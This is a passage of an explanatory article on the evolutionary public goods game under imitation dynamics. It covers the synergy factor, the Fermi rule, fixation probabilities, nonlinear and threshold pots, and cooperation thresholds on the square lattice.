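# The public goods game under imitation: how populations reach full cooperation or full defection

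## The game, the synergy factor and revision by imitation

The public goods game is a simple model of a group whose members can produce a shared benefit at a private cost. Each of the G members either pays 1 into a common pot or pays nothing. The pot is multiplied by r, the synergy factor, and divided equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. Players who pay are called cooperators, and those who do not are called defectors. Economists use the game to study free-riding in the laboratory. Biologists and physicists mostly study large populations that play in many such groups, where players now and then copy others who earn more. They ask whether the population ends up as all cooperators, all defectors or a lasting mix of the two.

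### Payoffs and the dilemma

Write N_C for the number of cooperators in a group, counting everybody in it. Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026), in *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, give the payoffs in what is now the usual form:

- a cooperator gets r·N_C/G − 1
- a defector gets r·N_C/G

In a group of G = 5 players with r = 3 and three cooperators, each cooperator contributes 1. The pot of 3 grows to 9, so every player receives 1.8. The two defectors keep all of it, while the cooperators each net 0.8. If one cooperator stops contributing, the pot of 2 grows to 6 and every share falls to 1.2. That player now keeps the full 1.2, up from 0.8, but the other four each lose 0.6, and the group's total earnings drop from 6 to 4. If every player defects for the same reason, everybody gets 0, although each would have netted 2 had all five contributed.

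The game is a social dilemma only when 1 < r < G. Adami, Schossau and Hintze (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Theory using Agent-based Methods*, derive this range from two conditions. First, a member of a group where everyone pays must do better than a member of a group where nobody pays, so r − 1 > 0. Second, a player must gain by not paying, whatever the others do. Paying 1 adds r to the pot, of which r/G comes back to the payer, so the net cost of paying is 1 − r/G, which is positive only if r < G. When r is below 1, the pot shrinks and paying is a waste for everyone. When r is above G, each player profits from their own contribution, so there is no conflict. With G = 2 the game becomes the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player model of the same conflict.

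Economists call the ratio r/G the marginal per-capita return, the amount that each unit contributed returns to each member. In the example it is 0.6. The ratio is useful because the temptation to defect depends on G as well as r. An r of 3 gives a return of 0.6 in a group of five but only 0.1 in a group of thirty. In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) separated the effects of group size and marginal return in the laboratory, and their results strongly supported the hypothesis that larger groups do worse when the marginal return falls as the group grows. Physicists usually fix G, very often at 5, and vary r. With G = 5, the dilemma range runs from r = 1 to r = 5, or from r/G = 0.2 to r/G = 1.

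Papers define N_C differently, which makes them harder to compare. In *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017), N_C is the number of *other* cooperators in the group, so a cooperator gets r(N_C + 1)/G − 1 and a defector gets r·N_C/G. The game is the same, but the two definitions lead to different comparisons. If N_C counts every cooperator in the group, the formulas compare two players who share a pot, and the defector always gets exactly 1 more, whatever the value of r. If N_C counts only the others, the formulas compare one player's two options, and defecting gives 1 − r/G more than cooperating. This difference is 0.4 in the example and becomes negative once r exceeds G. Which difference matters depends on how players revise their strategies.

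### From the laboratory to the lattice

The game began as an experiment with real money. *Public Goods* (Ledyard 1993), a survey of the early experimental work, describes a simple version in which four undergraduates get $5 each and privately put any part of it into an envelope. The experimenter adds up the contributions, doubles the total and divides it equally among the four. Each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to its giver, so a purely self-interested player gives nothing, but total contributions generally came to between 40% and 60% of the maximum. Designs varied a good deal. In 1981 Marwell and Ames had subjects split tokens between an "individual exchange", which paid a set amount per token, and a "group exchange", which represented the public good.

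The evolutionary version does not assume that players reason about the game, so it also applies to organisms that cannot. Each player has a strategy, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, introduce it with a colony of microbes, some of which release a chemical that benefits the whole colony but is a burden to produce. If the microbes reproduce in proportion to their net benefit, the producers' share of the colony grows or shrinks depending on whether their average payoff is higher or lower than the free-riders'. People who copy successful neighbours can produce nearly the same dynamics.

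Work on the evolutionary and spatial versions picked up around 2002, when Hauert, De Monte, Hofbauer and Sigmund analysed, in *Science*, public goods games that players may decline to join. That year Szabó and Hauert, in *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games*, put the players on a square grid, each in a group with its four nearest neighbours. They too were mainly interested in players who stay out, but they first ran the compulsory game with only cooperators and defectors. Researchers have since used that two-strategy game on a grid as the baseline for measuring the effects of additions to the model, and Perc and colleagues call it the null model of human cooperation in their 2017 review.

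### Revising a strategy

Play fixes the payoffs. What players then do with them is a separate step, strategy revision, and the payoff formulas leave it entirely open. The simulations of Javarone and Battiston (2016), in *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, show how the two steps fit together:

1. Start with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors.
2. Pick two connected players at random, x and y.
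3. Let both play in all the groups they belong to, and add up each one's payoffs.
4. Let y decide whether to take over x's strategy.
5. Go back to step 2, until everyone has the same strategy or the time limit runs out.

Only one player revises at a time. Some models let everyone revise at once, but the 2013 review by Perc and colleagues warns that this can produce spurious results, especially when players copy without error.

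For step 4 most of this literature uses the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a function in statistical physics. A player copies the role model with probability

1/(1 + exp[(own payoff − other's payoff)/K]).

With equal payoffs the probability is one half. It rises towards 1 as the role model's lead grows and falls towards 0 as the role model falls behind. The parameter K, the noise, sets how sharply the probability responds to the gap. Take the cooperator on 0.8 and the defector on 1.8 from the example above, and let each consider copying the other:

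| K | Cooperator copies defector | Defector copies cooperator |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 47.5% |

At K = 0.5, a common choice, the strategy with the higher payoff usually spreads, but roughly one time in eight a player copies someone who earns less. The reviews attribute such moves to errors of judgement or poor information. As K approaches 0, players copy only those who earn more. When K is very large, payoffs stop mattering, and a player is equally likely to copy the other strategy or keep their own. The game then turns into the voter model, in which people adopt a random neighbour's opinion regardless of its merits.

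The amount of noise that a given K represents depends on the scale of the payoffs. Szabó and Hauert scored each player only on the group centred on that player, while Javarone and Battiston added up payoffs over all five groups that a player on the grid belongs to. A K of 0.5 applied to a sum over five groups has the same effect as a K of 0.1 applied to the average, so the 2013 review divides the payoff gap by G·K. Szabó and Hauert also subtracted a small fixed cost of changing strategy from the role model's advantage, but most later papers leave out this cost.

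### Copying others and choosing for oneself

Imitation differs from best reply, in which a player works out what each option would earn, given what the others are doing, and picks the better one. When the cooperator earning 0.8 imitates, it compares its payoff with the defector's 1.8, but when it chooses a best reply, it compares its payoff with the 1.2 it would earn by defecting. Both comparisons favour defection here, and under the Fermi formula at K = 0.5 the cooperator switches with probability 88% in the first case and 69% in the second.

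With a larger r, best reply and imitation can lead to opposite choices. Let r = 6 in the same group of five with three cooperators. The cooperators net 2.6 and the defectors 3.6. A defector who switched to cooperating would get 3.8, so cooperating is the best reply. But a cooperator who imitates sees a defector earning 1 more and is likely to copy the defector, which lowers the cooperator's own payoff to 2.4.

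If players compared themselves only with members of their own group, imitation could never favour cooperators. Cooperators can spread only when the two players being compared draw on different pots. At r = 3, for example, a cooperator among four other cooperators nets 2, while a defector with a single cooperator in the group gets 0.6. The outcome therefore depends on who shares pots with whom and who copies whom. In a large population where both are random, imitation favours defectors below r = G and cooperators above it. Other arrangements can shift this threshold.

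### Why uniform populations stay uniform

A player who imitates can only adopt a strategy that someone else is using, so copying changes nothing once all players cooperate or all defect. Noise, set by K, changes the probability of copying but not which strategies are available to copy. Full cooperation and full defection are therefore absorbing states, which the population can enter but cannot leave. With r = 10 and G = 5, for example, a single contribution would benefit both the contributor and the population, but under pure imitation a population of defectors never makes one.

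Two changes to the rules would let a population leave full cooperation or full defection. Adami and colleagues point out that a lost strategy can come back if players occasionally switch at random (mutation, in the biological version). Best reply has a similar effect. The 2017 review describes a noisy form of it, the logit rule, in which players compare their own two options using the Fermi formula and can adopt a strategy that nobody around them uses.

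In a finite population with some noise, imitation must also eventually reach one of the two absorbing states. As long as both strategies are present in a connected population, some cooperator is linked to a defector, and each has a nonzero chance of copying the other. A long enough run of copies in one direction makes the population uniform, and even a very unlikely run will eventually occur given unlimited time. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) relies on the same fact about finite random processes in its study of a game about crime and inspection. The argument requires noise, because Takiguchi and Nemoto show that at K = 0 and r > G, on a random network where everyone has the same number of neighbours, defection can survive forever. A lone defector earns more than its neighbours, so one of them copies it. The two defectors then earn less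 than the cooperators around them, so one switches back and the cycle repeats.

Reaching full cooperation or full defection can also take longer than is practical to simulate. Javarone and Battiston stopped their runs after a million updates per player, and for some values of r the population was still mixed, with a stable share of cooperators. On a grid of 10,000 players, such a mixture is strictly speaking a very long delay before the population becomes uniform. It is permanent only in an idealised infinite population, which is why simulators use large grids. The 2017 review gives side lengths from 400 to 7,200 players, the largest of which makes a grid of about 52 million players.

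### Ordered phases, mixed phases and magnets

In this literature, a phase is a range of parameters over which the population ends up in the same kind of state. In an ordered phase only one strategy remains, so there are two ordered phases, full cooperation and full defection. In the mixed phase, which some papers call disordered or active, both strategies persist. Takiguchi and Nemoto label the three phases C, D and (C+D).

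Cooperators survive when r is above a lower threshold, r_c1, and defectors die out when r is above an upper threshold, r_c2. If the thresholds differ, cooperators and defectors coexist between them in a mixed phase. On the square grid with K = 0.5, the thresholds are about 3.74 and 5.49. In a large population that mixes at random, they coincide, so the population passes directly from full defection to full cooperation as r increases.

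Researchers measure order with the magnetization, M, the population average when each cooperator counts as +1 and each defector as −1. Full cooperation gives M = 1, full defection M = −1, and an even split M = 0. If ρ is the fraction of cooperators, then ρ = (M + 1)/2, so a population with 75% cooperators has M = 0.5.

Averaging M over repeated runs can hide bistability, in which some runs at the same setting end in full cooperation and others in full defection. If the runs split evenly, the average of M is 0, the same as for a population that stays evenly mixed in every run. Javarone and Battiston therefore also report the spread of ρ between runs and the average of |M|, which is 1 for the split runs and 0 for the mixed population.

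In *Conformity-Driven Agents Support Ordered Phases in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, Javarone, Antonioni and Caravelli (2016) use terms from the physics of magnets, calling coexistence the paramagnetic state and the victory of one strategy the ferromagnetic state. Each atom in a magnet carries a small magnetic moment, or spin, which in the simplest models points up or down. At low temperature the spins line up and the material is magnetic as a whole, but above a critical temperature they become disordered. The game is similar in that each player has two possible strategies, neighbours influence each other, and the population can change suddenly as one parameter moves.

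Physicists gained mainly methods for simulating large grids and for telling a gradual transition from an abrupt one, along with the finding that very different systems can follow the same mathematical law close to a transition. The analogy is much weaker as a literal mapping. Szabó and Hauert suggested that r might act like an external magnetic field favouring cooperation and K like temperature, but thought a direct mapping impossible for their model, where the income of players who stay out also matters. Javarone and colleagues instead treated r as an inverse temperature. Imitation also differs from a magnet in that an imitator surrounded by players of its own kind can never flip, whereas heat can flip a spin whose neighbours all point the same way. The logit rule is closer to a real magnet in this respect.

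## A well-mixed population, large and small

In a well-mixed population, nobody has fixed neighbours, so cooperators cannot cluster and the game can be solved with algebra. The solution shows why a very large population switches abruptly at r = G. The threshold is higher in small populations, where chance can lead to the less likely outcome.

### The payoff gap

Suppose that a share x of a very large population cooperates and that groups of G players form at random. Every player then has G − 1 co-players, of whom (G − 1)x cooperate on average. That average is the same for a cooperator and a defector, because the draw ignores strategies. The expected payoffs are:

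- r[(G − 1)x + 1]/G − 1 for a cooperator
- r(G − 1)x/G for a defector

Subtracting the second from the first cancels every term with x in it and leaves the payoff gap

Δ = r/G − 1.

With G = 5 and r = 4, the gap is −0.2, so cooperators earn 0.2 less than defectors on average, whether they make up 1% or 99% of the population. A player comparing their own two options would find the same difference, so imitation and best reply both favor defection here.

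The gap can be positive even though defectors earn exactly 1 more than cooperators in every mixed group. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds inside every group reverses in the average over all groups. With r = 6 and an even split, the average cooperator is in a group with three cooperators, counting itself, and nets 2.6, while the average defector is in a group with two and gets 2.4. Cooperators are in better groups on average because each adds its own contribution to its group.

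### From the gap to the final state

At each step one random player revises and another random player serves as the role model. The number of cooperators can change in two ways:

1. It rises by one if the reviser defects, the role model cooperates and the reviser copies. This has probability (1 − x)x/(1 + e^(−Δ/K)).
2. It falls by one if the reviser cooperates, the role model defects and the reviser copies. This has probability x(1 − x)/(1 + e^(Δ/K)).

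The difference between the two is the expected change:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(Δ/2K) = x(1 − x) tanh[(r/G − 1)/2K],

where t counts revisions per player. The function tanh runs from −1 to 1 and has the same sign as its argument. The factor x(1 − x) is the chance that a defector meets a cooperator in a given order. It peaks at an even split and vanishes when the population is uniform.

*Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco, 2006) derives an equation of this form for two-player games. If the gap Δ is small compared with K, tanh(Δ/2K) is nearly Δ/2K, and the result is the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average.

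Since Δ does not contain x, the cooperator share moves in the same direction from every starting mix. Below r = G it falls until everybody defects, and above r = G it rises until everybody cooperates. At r = G, Δ is zero and any mix stays the same. The final share of cooperators therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as r passes G. In *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, Hintze and Adami (2012) call this a first-order transition, the physics term for a discontinuous change such as the freezing of water.

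Noise affects only how fast the population approaches full cooperation or full defection. In the equation, the odds of cooperation, x/(1 − x), change by a constant factor in every round of revisions. For r = 4, G = 5 and K = 0.5 the factor is 0.82, and a population that starts evenly split falls below 1% cooperators after about 23 revisions per player. With K = 10 the same decline takes about 460 revisions per player. The decline is also slower close to the threshold, taking about 230 revisions per player at r = 4.9 and K = 0.5.

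The derivation assumes that players compare average payoffs, as they would after many games between revisions. If they instead compare what each earned in one random group, some defectors do badly because their group has few cooperators, and some cooperators do well because theirs has many. For r = 4, K = 0.5 and an even split, averaging over all such draws changes the tanh factor from −0.20 to −0.11, so cooperators decline at a little over half the speed. The threshold stays at r = G, because a lucky draw for the cooperator is as likely as an equally lucky draw for the defector. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, simulated such random groups and likewise found only full defection or full cooperation, with cooperators surviving only for r > G.

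The same algebra applies when players decide whether to take something and the group splits the bill, as housemates do with electricity. Wang and Szolnoki (2022) study this game in *A reversed form of public goods game*. Taking a good worth 1 adds λ to the bill, where λ is a waste factor between 1 and the group size. With λ = 4 and five housemates, a heavy user gains 1 and pays 0.8 as their share of the extra bill, so restraint costs 0.2, the same gap as at r = 4. Wang and Szolnoki found that λ takes the place of r, and the population again ends in full restraint or full overuse.

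### Why small populations need a larger r

In a population of Z players with i cooperators, a cooperator's possible co-players include only i − 1 cooperators, because nobody can be their own co-player. A defector's include all i. The defector therefore meets slightly more cooperators:

- a cooperator has (G − 1)(i − 1)/(Z − 1) cooperating co-players on average
- a defector has (G − 1)i/(Z − 1)

Putting these into the payoffs and subtracting gives

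Δ = (r/G)(Z − G)/(Z − 1) − 1.

The number of cooperators has cancelled again, so the gap is still the same for every mix. Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations*, obtain the same expression by summing over all the groups that a random draw can produce. The gap is positive when r exceeds

r* = G(Z − 1)/(Z − G).

For groups of five, r* is 5.02 in a population of 1,000, 5.21 in a population of 100, 9 in a population of ten, and 25 in a population of six. The correction is negligible in most simulations, but it could matter a lot in a laboratory session with a dozen or two participants.

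Let p be the probability that the role model shares the pot that determines the player's payoff. One unit from a cooperator adds r/G to its own payoff and, on average, p·r/G to the payoff of the defector it compares itself with. Everybody else's contributions reach both players equally on average. The cooperator's expected payoff therefore exceeds the defector's by (1 − p)r/G − 1, so the threshold for r is G/(1 − p). In a finite population with random groups, p = (G − 1)/(Z − 1), which gives the expression above. In a very large population, p is effectively 0 and the threshold is G.

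### When everybody shares one pot

When Z = G, the whole population is a single group, so p = 1 and the gap is −1 for any r. Suppose there are five players, three of them cooperators, and r = 10. The pot is worth 30 and each share is 6, so cooperators net 5 and defectors get 6. If a cooperator copies a defector, the pot shrinks to 20 and each share to 4, so the player who switched loses 1 and everyone else loses 2. Defectors still earn 1 more than the remaining cooperators, so the copying continues until everyone defects and earns nothing, although full cooperation would have given each player 9.

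Hauert and McAvoy call defection in these conditions an act of spite, in which a player accepts a loss to impose a larger one on others. An imitator need not intend this, because it considers only who earns more, not whether everyone's payoff is falling.

Some authors put the well-mixed threshold at r = G, while others write that cooperators can never survive in a well-mixed population. Both are correct for the model they use. Takiguchi and Nemoto derive the same tanh equation but with a different gap, because they treat the two players in a comparison as neighbours on a network. Each player then belongs to the other's group, and the remaining members are random. Both groups have the same expected number of cooperators, so the defector earns 1 more at every r.

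Flores and colleagues tried all three arrangements:

- With the whole population as each player's group, cooperators died out at every r.
- With G − 1 random co-players for each player, the switch came at r = G.
- With the two compared players always in each other's groups, cooperators died out even above r = G.

The first and third arrangements have p = 1, and the second has p close to 0. "Well-mixed" normally means independent random groups, and r = G is the better baseline for judging whether a network helps cooperators. Almost any network would look helpful against the other baseline. But players on a network share pots with their neighbours, so a network has to overcome that disadvantage to bring the threshold below G.

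### The chance of ending in full cooperation

The equation for dx/dt is deterministic, but a finite population changes one imitation at a time, and each imitation is partly random. Traulsen and colleagues add a random term to the equation whose size is √(x(1 − x)/Z), so the fluctuations shrink as the population size Z grows. In a small population, they can lead to full cooperation even when r is below the threshold. The probability of this outcome, called a fixation probability, has an exact formula here because the payoff gap between cooperators and defectors does not depend on x.

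Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, set out the calculation for a general two-strategy game. Applied to this one, it runs as follows:

1. Let φ_i be the probability of ending in full cooperation from i cooperators. Then φ_0 = 0 and φ_Z = 1.
2. The number of cooperators moves down with probability T− and up with probability T+. The chance of drawing a cooperator and a defector is the same for both, so it cancels from the ratio, leaving T−/T+ = e^(−Δ/K). Call this ratio γ.
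3. The chance of success now must equal the average chance after the next step. This gives φ_(i+1) − φ_i = γ(φ_i − φ_(i−1)), so each extra cooperator improves the odds by γ times as much as the one before.
4. The increments form a geometric series that adds up to 1. Summing the first i of them gives φ_i = (1 − γ^i)/(1 − γ^Z).

Written out in full, the probability is

φ_i = (1 − e^(−iΔ/K))/(1 − e^(−ZΔ/K)).

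When the gap is zero, the formula reduces to i/Z, so a strategy's chance of taking over the population equals its starting share. Traulsen and colleagues tested a version of the formula on a prisoner's dilemma with 20 players, and it agreed very closely with simulations of 10,000 runs per starting point.

With 100 players in groups of five, r = 4 and half the players cooperating at the start, the gap is 0.8 × 95/99 − 1 = −0.232. At K = 0.5, γ is 1.59, so 39% of the changes in the number of cooperators are increases. Full cooperation requires a net gain of 50 cooperators before a net loss of 50, and the chance of this is about 8 in 100 billion. At K = 10, γ is 1.02, 49.4% of the changes are increases, and the chance of full cooperation is about 0.24.

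The outcome depends on the number of players as much as on the noise, because a small bias adds up over a longer walk. These are the chances of full cooperation at r = 4 and G = 5 from an even split:

| Population | K = 0.5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0006 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.00000000008 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | below 10⁻⁸⁸ | 0.00004 |

Large populations therefore almost always follow the deterministic equation, even when copying is very noisy. In a small population with noisy copying, the ordered phase below the threshold is only a tendency towards full defection, and a researcher could easily infer the wrong phase from a few simulation runs.

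The asymmetry is starker when all but one player start with the same strategy. In the same population of 100 at K = 0.5, a lone defector among 99 cooperators takes over with probability 0.37, while a lone cooperator among 99 defectors takes over with probability about 4 × 10⁻²¹. At K = 10, these probabilities are 0.025 and 0.0026, compared with 0.01 for a player whose strategy makes no difference.

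### What random switching changes

Such lone players appear only if players sometimes switch at random. Suppose that at each step, with probability μ, one random player takes up the opposite strategy whatever the payoffs, through a mutation, a mistake or an experiment. Hauert and McAvoy's version of the rule changes the equation for the Fermi rule to

dx/dt = (1 − μ)x(1 − x) tanh(Δ/2K) + μ(1 − 2x).

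The last term pushes the population towards an even split, since the more common strategy has more players to lose. At x = 0 it equals μ, so full defection is no longer a resting point, and neither is full cooperation. Every r now has one stable mixture instead. Solving for it with G = 5 and K = 0.5 gives these shares of cooperators:

| r | μ = 0.1% | μ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 4.5 | 1% | 9% |
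| 4.9 | 5% | 29% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 5.1 | 95% | 71% |
| 5.5 | 99% | 91% |
| 6 | 99.5% | 95% |

Random switching turns the jump at r = G into a slope, which is steeper when switching is rarer. The ordered phases no longer strictly exist, but at low μ the population stays close to them except in a narrow band around the threshold. The mixture inside that band is unrelated to the mixed phase on a grid, because it would vanish without random switching.

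Hintze and Adami saw this rounding in simulations of 1,024 individuals who each played with four random co-players. Each individual inherited a probability of cooperating, which a mutation could replace with a random number between 0 and 1. At every update, offspring replaced the 2% of the population that died, and individuals with higher accumulated payoffs had more offspring. Most of the paper concerns punishment, but they also ran the game without it, at mutation rates of 1% and 2%. Some cooperation appeared well below r = 5, and the average probability of cooperating passed one half very close to r = 5. The threshold was about the same with reproduction instead of copying, which suggests that it does not depend much on the details of the revision rule, at least while groups stay random.

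They also raised r slowly from a low value and then lowered it again, and found a slight lag in the population's response even without punishment. The equation above has only one stable state for each r, so it predicts that the population's final state doesn't depend on earlier values of r. The lag may arise because the population changes slowly near the threshold, where the gap is close to zero.

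Very rare switching has a different effect in a finite population. When one player deviates from a uniform population, the new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next deviation. The population is therefore nearly always uniform and occasionally flips between full cooperation and full defection. Hauert and McAvoy give the condition as μZ² much smaller than 1, and Adami and colleagues also put the threshold for μ at about 1/Z². For 100 players, μ has to be well below one in 10,000.

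The two takeover probabilities determine how long the population spends in each state. Their ratio is e^((Z − 1)Δ/K), so the share of time in full cooperation is 1/(1 + e^(−(Z − 1)Δ/K)), which is one half at r*. For 100 players at r = 4, the share is 9% with K = 10 and practically zero with K = 0.5. It rises from 10% to 90% between r = 5.15 and r = 5.27 at K = 0.5, and between r = 4.05 and r = 6.37 at K = 10. A larger population or more exact copying makes this rise happen over a narrower range of r.

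### Pots that grow unevenly

So far each contribution has added the same amount, r, to the pot. This linear assumption removes x from the gap and is probably the least realistic part of the model. Hauert and McAvoy quote the biologists Archetti and Scheuring, who knew of no linear public good outside behavioural experiments. When yeast cells release an enzyme, hunters surround an animal or countries protect a fishery, the return on each contribution may rise or fall with the number who take part.

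Traulsen and Hauert list four possible patterns for two competing strategies in a large population: one strategy always wins, all mixes are equally stable, the two settle into a lasting mixture, or the winner depends on the starting point. The linear game allows only the first two, but all four are possible when the gap changes with x.

Hauert and McAvoy let the multiplier itself rise or fall in a straight line, from r_1 when one member pays to r_G when all do. The gap in a large population becomes

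Δ(x) = [r_1 + 2x(r_G − r_1)]/G − 1.

Suppose five players face a multiplier that rises in equal steps from 1 with one contributor to 4 with five. The pot is then worth 1, 3.5, 7.5, 13 or 20, depending on how many contribute. Contributing raises a player's own payoff only if it adds more than 5 to the pot, as the fourth and fifth contributions do. When everybody cooperates, each player nets 3 and a lone defector would get 13/5 = 2.6, so full cooperation is stable. When everybody defects, a lone cooperator would net −0.8, so full defection is also stable. Cooperators and defectors have equal expected payoffs when the fraction of cooperators is x = 2/3. A population that starts above this fraction goes to full cooperation and one that starts below it goes to full defection, although the multiplier never reaches the group size G = 5.

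In general, both ordered states are stable when r_1 < G and 2r_G > G + r_1. Both conditions can hold only if returns grow with participation. Diminishing returns can make both states unstable. If the multiplier falls from 6 to 4, the first contribution repays its giver but the third does not, and a large population settles at 25% cooperators from any mixed start. Traulsen and Hauert note that the average time for a finite population to leave such a mixture and become uniform grows exponentially with population size.

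Some public goods do not exist at all until enough people pay, such as a bridge or a crowdfunded project. *Optimal strategies and cost-benefit analysis of the n-player weightlifting game* describes a model by Pacheco and colleagues in which the pot is worth nothing with fewer than M payers and has its usual value from M upwards. A contribution now matters most when exactly M − 1 co-players pay, because it brings the whole pot into being. In a large population the gap is

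Δ(x) = (r/G)[P(at least M co-players pay) + M·P(exactly M − 1 pay)] − 1.

If nobody else pays and M is 2 or more, a contribution is simply lost. Full defection is therefore stable at every r, including values above G, where the linear game would end in full cooperation. The opposite end depends on M:

- **M = G.** Everybody has to pay, and *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games* identifies this case as a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who catch a stag only if all of them take part. For G = 5 the gap is rx⁴ − 1, so full cooperation is stable for any r above 1. At r = 3 the population needs to start with more than 76% cooperators to get there.
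- **M = 3, G = 5, r = 4.** A population that starts with more than about 41% cooperators settles at a mixture of about 82%. It cannot reach full cooperation, because with four payers present the fifth contribution adds only the usual 4 to the pot.
- **M = 3, G = 5, r = 6.** Both ordered states are stable, and the dividing line is at about 29% cooperators.

*Beneficial laggards*, a study of competing groups, also notes that the stable level of cooperation in threshold games depends on the cost of contributing and the initial share of cooperators. One can learn little about such a game from a single outcome at a given r without knowing the initial share.

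As in the linear case, if the whole population forms one group, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators however the pot grows with contributions, so imitation leads to full defection. *Dying to cooperate* mentions this outcome for stag hunts in which the group is the whole population.

The other limit is the very long run, in which a population with two stable ordered states and rare random switching eventually crosses from one to the other. Under the Fermi rule, the sum of the gaps over all possible mixes determines which state it occupies more often. Hauert and McAvoy find that for their straight-line multiplier only r_G matters, and cooperation is favoured if r_G exceeds G(Z − 1)/(Z − G), the same threshold as in the linear game. So in the example where the multiplier climbs from 1 to 4, a population would spend most of its time in full defection, even though full cooperation is stable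 once reached. The all-or-nothing pot behaves similarly in a large population, since the average of rx⁴ over all x is r/5. With many players and little noise, however, a crossing requires such an unlikely run of copies that the starting point decides the outcome for any realistic length of time.

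## The square lattice: two ordered phases with a mixed phase between them

A population that mixes at random switches from full defection to full cooperation at a single value of r. On a square grid, where players have fixed neighbours, some cooperators survive well below r = G and some defectors survive above it, so a mixed phase separates the two ordered phases. Researchers locate the ends of the mixed phase by simulation, but counting payoffs by hand explains much of why they lie where they do.

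### The standard model

Each site of the grid holds one player, and opposite edges are joined so there is no boundary. A player and its four nearest neighbours form a group, so G = 5. Every player is the centre of one group and therefore belongs to five, its own and the four centred on its neighbours. A cooperator contributes 1 to each of its five groups, and a player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from all five.

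Players start as cooperators or defectors with equal probability. They then revise one at a time, comparing total payoffs with a random neighbour under the Fermi rule with K = 0.5. Where the population ends up depends on r:

- Below r = 3.74, everybody defects.
- Between 3.74 and 5.49, cooperators and defectors coexist, and the share of cooperators grows with r.
- Above 5.49, everybody cooperates.

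According to the 2017 review by Perc and colleagues, both transitions are continuous. The share of cooperators rises gradually from zero as r passes 3.74, and the share of defectors falls gradually to zero as r approaches 5.49, unlike the jump at r = 5 under random mixing.

When r is between 3.74 and 5, the grid preserves cooperators who would die out in a well-mixed population. This is called network reciprocity. Cooperators who cluster mostly share pots with one another, while defectors outside the cluster mostly share pots with other defectors. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, trace the idea to Nowak and May, who found it in the prisoner's dilemma. Between 5 and 5.49 the grid instead preserves defectors, even though each unit paid returns more than 1 to the payer. The two effects are not equally strong, since Javarone and Battiston found that the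 value of r at which the two strategies are equally common is always below 5.

### Where 3.74 and 5.49 come from

The thresholds come from Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*. They simulated grids with sides of 400 to 1,600 players for up to 100,000 steps, with each player getting one chance to revise per step on average. The paper plots the thresholds as lines in a diagram of r/G against K/G but does not give the two values in the text. The values appeared in print the following year, when Szolnoki and Perc (2010), in *Reward and cooperation in the spatial public goods game*, used 3.74 and 5.49 as benchmarks for a game with rewards, and Helbing and colleagues did the same for a game with punishment. Both cite the 2009 paper, and the 2017 review repeats the values. Javarone and Battiston quote them as 3.75 and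 5.5, which looks like rounding.

Changes to the set-up shift the thresholds far more than rounding does. *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations* (2021) starts from the same lower threshold of 3.74, then multiplies all payoffs by 0.266, which raises it to 4.33. This has the same effect as raising K from 0.5 to about 1.9. The thresholds 3.74 and 5.49 therefore hold for a noise level of K = 0.5 and payoffs summed over five groups of five.

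### Counting payoffs at a border

A player's payoff is r/5 times the number of contributions in its five pots, minus 5 if the player cooperates. A cooperator who contributes to several of these pots is counted once for each. Flores and colleagues simplify the count by noting that a cooperator contributes to all five of its own pots, two of the pots of each nearest or diagonal neighbour, and one pot of each player two steps away in a straight line. These weights add up to 5 + 8 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 25, the most contributions that five pots can hold.

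Take a straight border with cooperators on one side and defectors on the other. The five groups of a cooperator on the border contain:

- 4 cooperators in its own group
- 4 in each of the two groups centred on its neighbours along the border
- 5 in the group centred on the cooperator behind it
- 1 in the group centred on the defector opposite

The numbers of cooperators in the cooperator's five groups add up to 18, so it earns 18r/5 − 5. The defector opposite has 1 cooperator in its own group, 1 in each of the two groups centred on its neighbours along the border, 4 in the group centred on the cooperator it faces, and none in the group centred on the defector behind it. These add up to 7, so the defector earns 7r/5. The cooperator earns more when 11r/5 > 5, or r > 25/11 ≈ 2.27.

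A single defector in a population of cooperators has 4 cooperators in each of its five groups, so it counts 20 contributions and earns 4r. A cooperator next to it has 4 cooperators in its own group, 4 in the group centred on the defector, and 5 in each of its other three groups. It counts 23 contributions and earns 23r/5 − 5. The cooperator earns more only when 3r/5 > 5, or r > 25/3 ≈ 8.33.

The value 25/3 also follows from the formula G/(1 − p) for the threshold in a mixed population, where p is the chance that the role model shares the player's pot. Neighbours on the grid share two of their five pots, so p = 2/5 and G/(1 − p) = 5/(3/5) = 25/3 ≈ 8.33. This threshold applies to any neighbouring cooperator and defector with equally good surroundings.

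A random starting grid puts players in that position on average. At r = 4, the average cooperator next to a defector starts with a payoff of 6.2 and the defector with 8.8, so defectors spread first. Helbing and colleagues saw this in simulations that also included cooperators who punish. Defectors soon took over almost everywhere and left islands of cooperators, which then started to grow if r and the punishment were high enough. Whether cooperation survives depends on what happens at the edges of these islands.

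### Why the real thresholds lie elsewhere

If cooperators gained ground wherever a straight border favoured them, they would survive from r = 2.27. But islands are small and have corners, and their edges do not stay straight. The same counting method gives the point from which the cooperator is ahead in other local patterns:

| Local pattern | Cooperator's count | Defector's count | Cooperator ahead from |
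|---|---|---|---|
| Straight border | 18 | 7 | r = 2.27 |
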